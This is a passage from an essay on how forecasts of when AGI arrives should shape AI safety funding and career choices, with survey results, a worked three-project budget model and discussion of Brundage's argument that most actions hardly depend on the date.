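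Funding data are even less helpful, because they don't show how soon anyone expects the grants to pay off. Manifund, for example, reports only that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams cover a range of dates. Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving now puts more effort into seeking out missing projects because of shorter timelines, and that it closed an open call for proposals to free staff for this. The field's largest funder has therefore moved towards preparing for early AGI, but outsiders can't tell how far.

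*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) asked 59 people at a summit that February what should get more or less support. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. This roughly matches what MacAskill and Taylor recommend.

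Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen.

These answers describe the changes respondents want, so they don't show how resources are currently divided. Some respondents may have answered "more" for every area, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and moved resources between areas. Commenters on the survey also complained that most of the people invited to the summit came from one part of the field.

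### Dividing 100 units among three projects

A simple calculation shows how a forecast should affect a budget. A funder has 100 units to divide among three projects, which pay off in 1, 5 and 12 years. Each project is useful only if AGI arrives after it pays off. Slower projects do more good if they finish in time, with payoffs of 10, 12 and 15. If S(t) is the chance that AGI has not arrived by year t, the funder should choose the amounts a, b and c to maximise

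10 × S(1) × √a + 12 × S(5) × √b + 15 × S(12) × √c

Returns diminish with the square root of funding (a returns exponent of 0.5), so the best amount for each project is proportional to the square of the product of its payoff and its chance of being in time. With a 10% chance of AGI spread evenly over the next ten years, those products are about 9.9, 11.4 and 13.2. Their squares are about 98, 130 and 175, so the slowest project gets 175/403 of the budget, or about 43 units.

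The table gives the best split for several forecasts. In every forecast but the last, the chance of AGI is the same each year. The uncertain funder thinks the long and short forecasts are equally likely to be right.

| Forecast | Chance of AGI within ten years | One-year project | Five-year project | Twelve-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly below Colbourn's line | 8% | 23.7 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
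| Long | 10% | 24.3 | 32.2 | 43.4 |
| Slightly above Colbourn's line | 12% | 25.0 | 32.5 | 42.5 |
| More likely than not | 60% | 50.2 | 34.7 | 15.0 |
| Short | 90% | 80.5 | 18.4 | 1.1 |
| Uncertain | 50% | 42.5 | 30.8 | 26.8 |

If the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 8% to 12%, the funder should move only about two units out of the slowest project. If she keeps her old split, she loses about 0.02% of the expected good. If the chance rises from 10% to 60%, she should move 28 units out of that project, and she would lose 6% of the expected good by keeping her old split. With Cook's returns exponent of 0.3 instead of the square root, she should move 21 units instead of 28.

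The uncertain funder keeps more than a quarter of her money in the slowest project, even though she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If she instead planned as though AGI would certainly arrive in year ten, she would give that project nothing and expect to do about 16% less good. Another funder who also gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years, but the same chance every year, should put only 21 units into the slowest project, because she thinks AGI is less likely to take much longer than ten years.

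The payoffs can matter as much as the probabilities. If urgent work has twice the leverage the funder first assumed, the one-year project's payoff doubles to 20, and at a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, the best amount to spend on it rises from 24 units to 56. Raising the chance of AGI to 60% would increase it by less. The calculation assumes that quick work keeps its full value if AGI comes late. If that work became obsolete, a funder with a long timeline should spend even more on the slower projects.

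### Choices that hardly depend on the date

Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, argues that most of what people should do about AI is the same for any reasonable forecast. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, grants that a deadline of one year calls for different actions from a deadline of a hundred. But for less extreme dates he lists work that he thinks should go as fast as possible anyway:

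- setting norms for what AI researchers publish
- assessing the risks of AI systems more rigorously
- helping AI developers coordinate and share safety methods
- getting competent, well-intentioned people into companies and governments
- starting serious regulation
- doing basic safety and policy research

Many of these projects also help with existing AI, so they do some good even if AGI is far away. For example, a company that learns to test today's models carefully will have experienced staff when it builds more dangerous ones. Brundage recalls that he and his colleagues at OpenAI were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but that knowing this did little to help them prepare. They still had to study each system's risks once it existed and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

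Some advocates of a pause in AI development similarly urge people to choose work that does not depend on a forecast, such as asking legislators for a pause. The request makes sense whether AGI is two years away or twenty, although a campaign with two years left would have to work much faster.

Several commenters on Brundage's essay thought he had underestimated how much timelines matter. One pointed out that doubling the chance of AGI within ten years can justify spending twice as much on a project that helps only if AGI arrives by then. This may decide whether projects that could use billions of dollars go ahead. Brundage accepted that funding a leading AI lab could be an example, though he thought it was less sensitive to timelines than it seemed.

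A safety researcher described how his work would depend on when AGI arrives. If it were five years away, he would scale up the best existing methods, whatever their faults. With ten years, he would try to make conceptual progress that others could build on. With twenty, he would spend more time clarifying the problems and mentoring people. He thought the proportional difference between timelines mattered, so the gap between five and ten years is much bigger than the gap between twenty and twenty-five.

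Brundage's argument therefore works better for broad goals than for particular jobs or budgets. Even if everyone agrees that governments need competent staff, a funder still has to choose between hiring experienced lawyers this year and paying for students' degrees. Another commenter wanted to know whether the chance of AGI by a given date was 1% or more than 10%, but cared much less about differences above 10%. That distinction may be enough to decide whether alignment deserves attention at all, but not to divide a budget. In the calculation above, a rise from 1% to 10% moves only about four units out of the slowest project, far fewer than a rise from 10% to 60% does.

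### Why people with the same forecast should act differently

A student, a researcher at an AI company and a large funder might all give AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years. Each could choose between urgent work, which helps only if AGI arrives by then, and long-payoff work, which helps only if it arrives later.

The student knows too little to do much good now. Urgent work might do 2 units of good if AGI comes early, while finishing her training might do 10 if it comes late. The expected values are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should keep studying. The company researcher already has access to the newest models and to the people who decide how to use them. If his urgent work would do 20 units of good and his long-payoff work 6, the expected values are 6 and 4.2, so he should do the urgent work. His advantage may also be temporary, because another company could take the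 lead.

A large funder should support both urgent work and work that takes longer to produce results. One student or researcher has little effect on the returns to further work in an area, so each can concentrate on one kind. A funder who gives a billion dollars to urgent work will run out of good projects there while good slower projects still need money. Campos similarly thinks that planning for every possible AGI date is too demanding for individuals and small organisations, so they should aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year, while large funders consider the whole range of dates.

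Ord also recommends that people specialise. Those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade should not give it up because AGI might come first. He warns against choosing the plan that would cause the least regret. Someone who spends four years on a project and then sees AGI make it useless may feel foolish, but the project could still have been the best choice when it began.

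This division of labour can fail if everyone prepares for the same date. A student can't work out from her own forecast alone whether the field is short of people preparing for 2028 or for 2040. She would also need to know what everyone else is working on, and so far nobody has collected that information. Large funders are in the best position to collect it, because they see thousands of applications and could ask each applicant when the work is likely to be useful.
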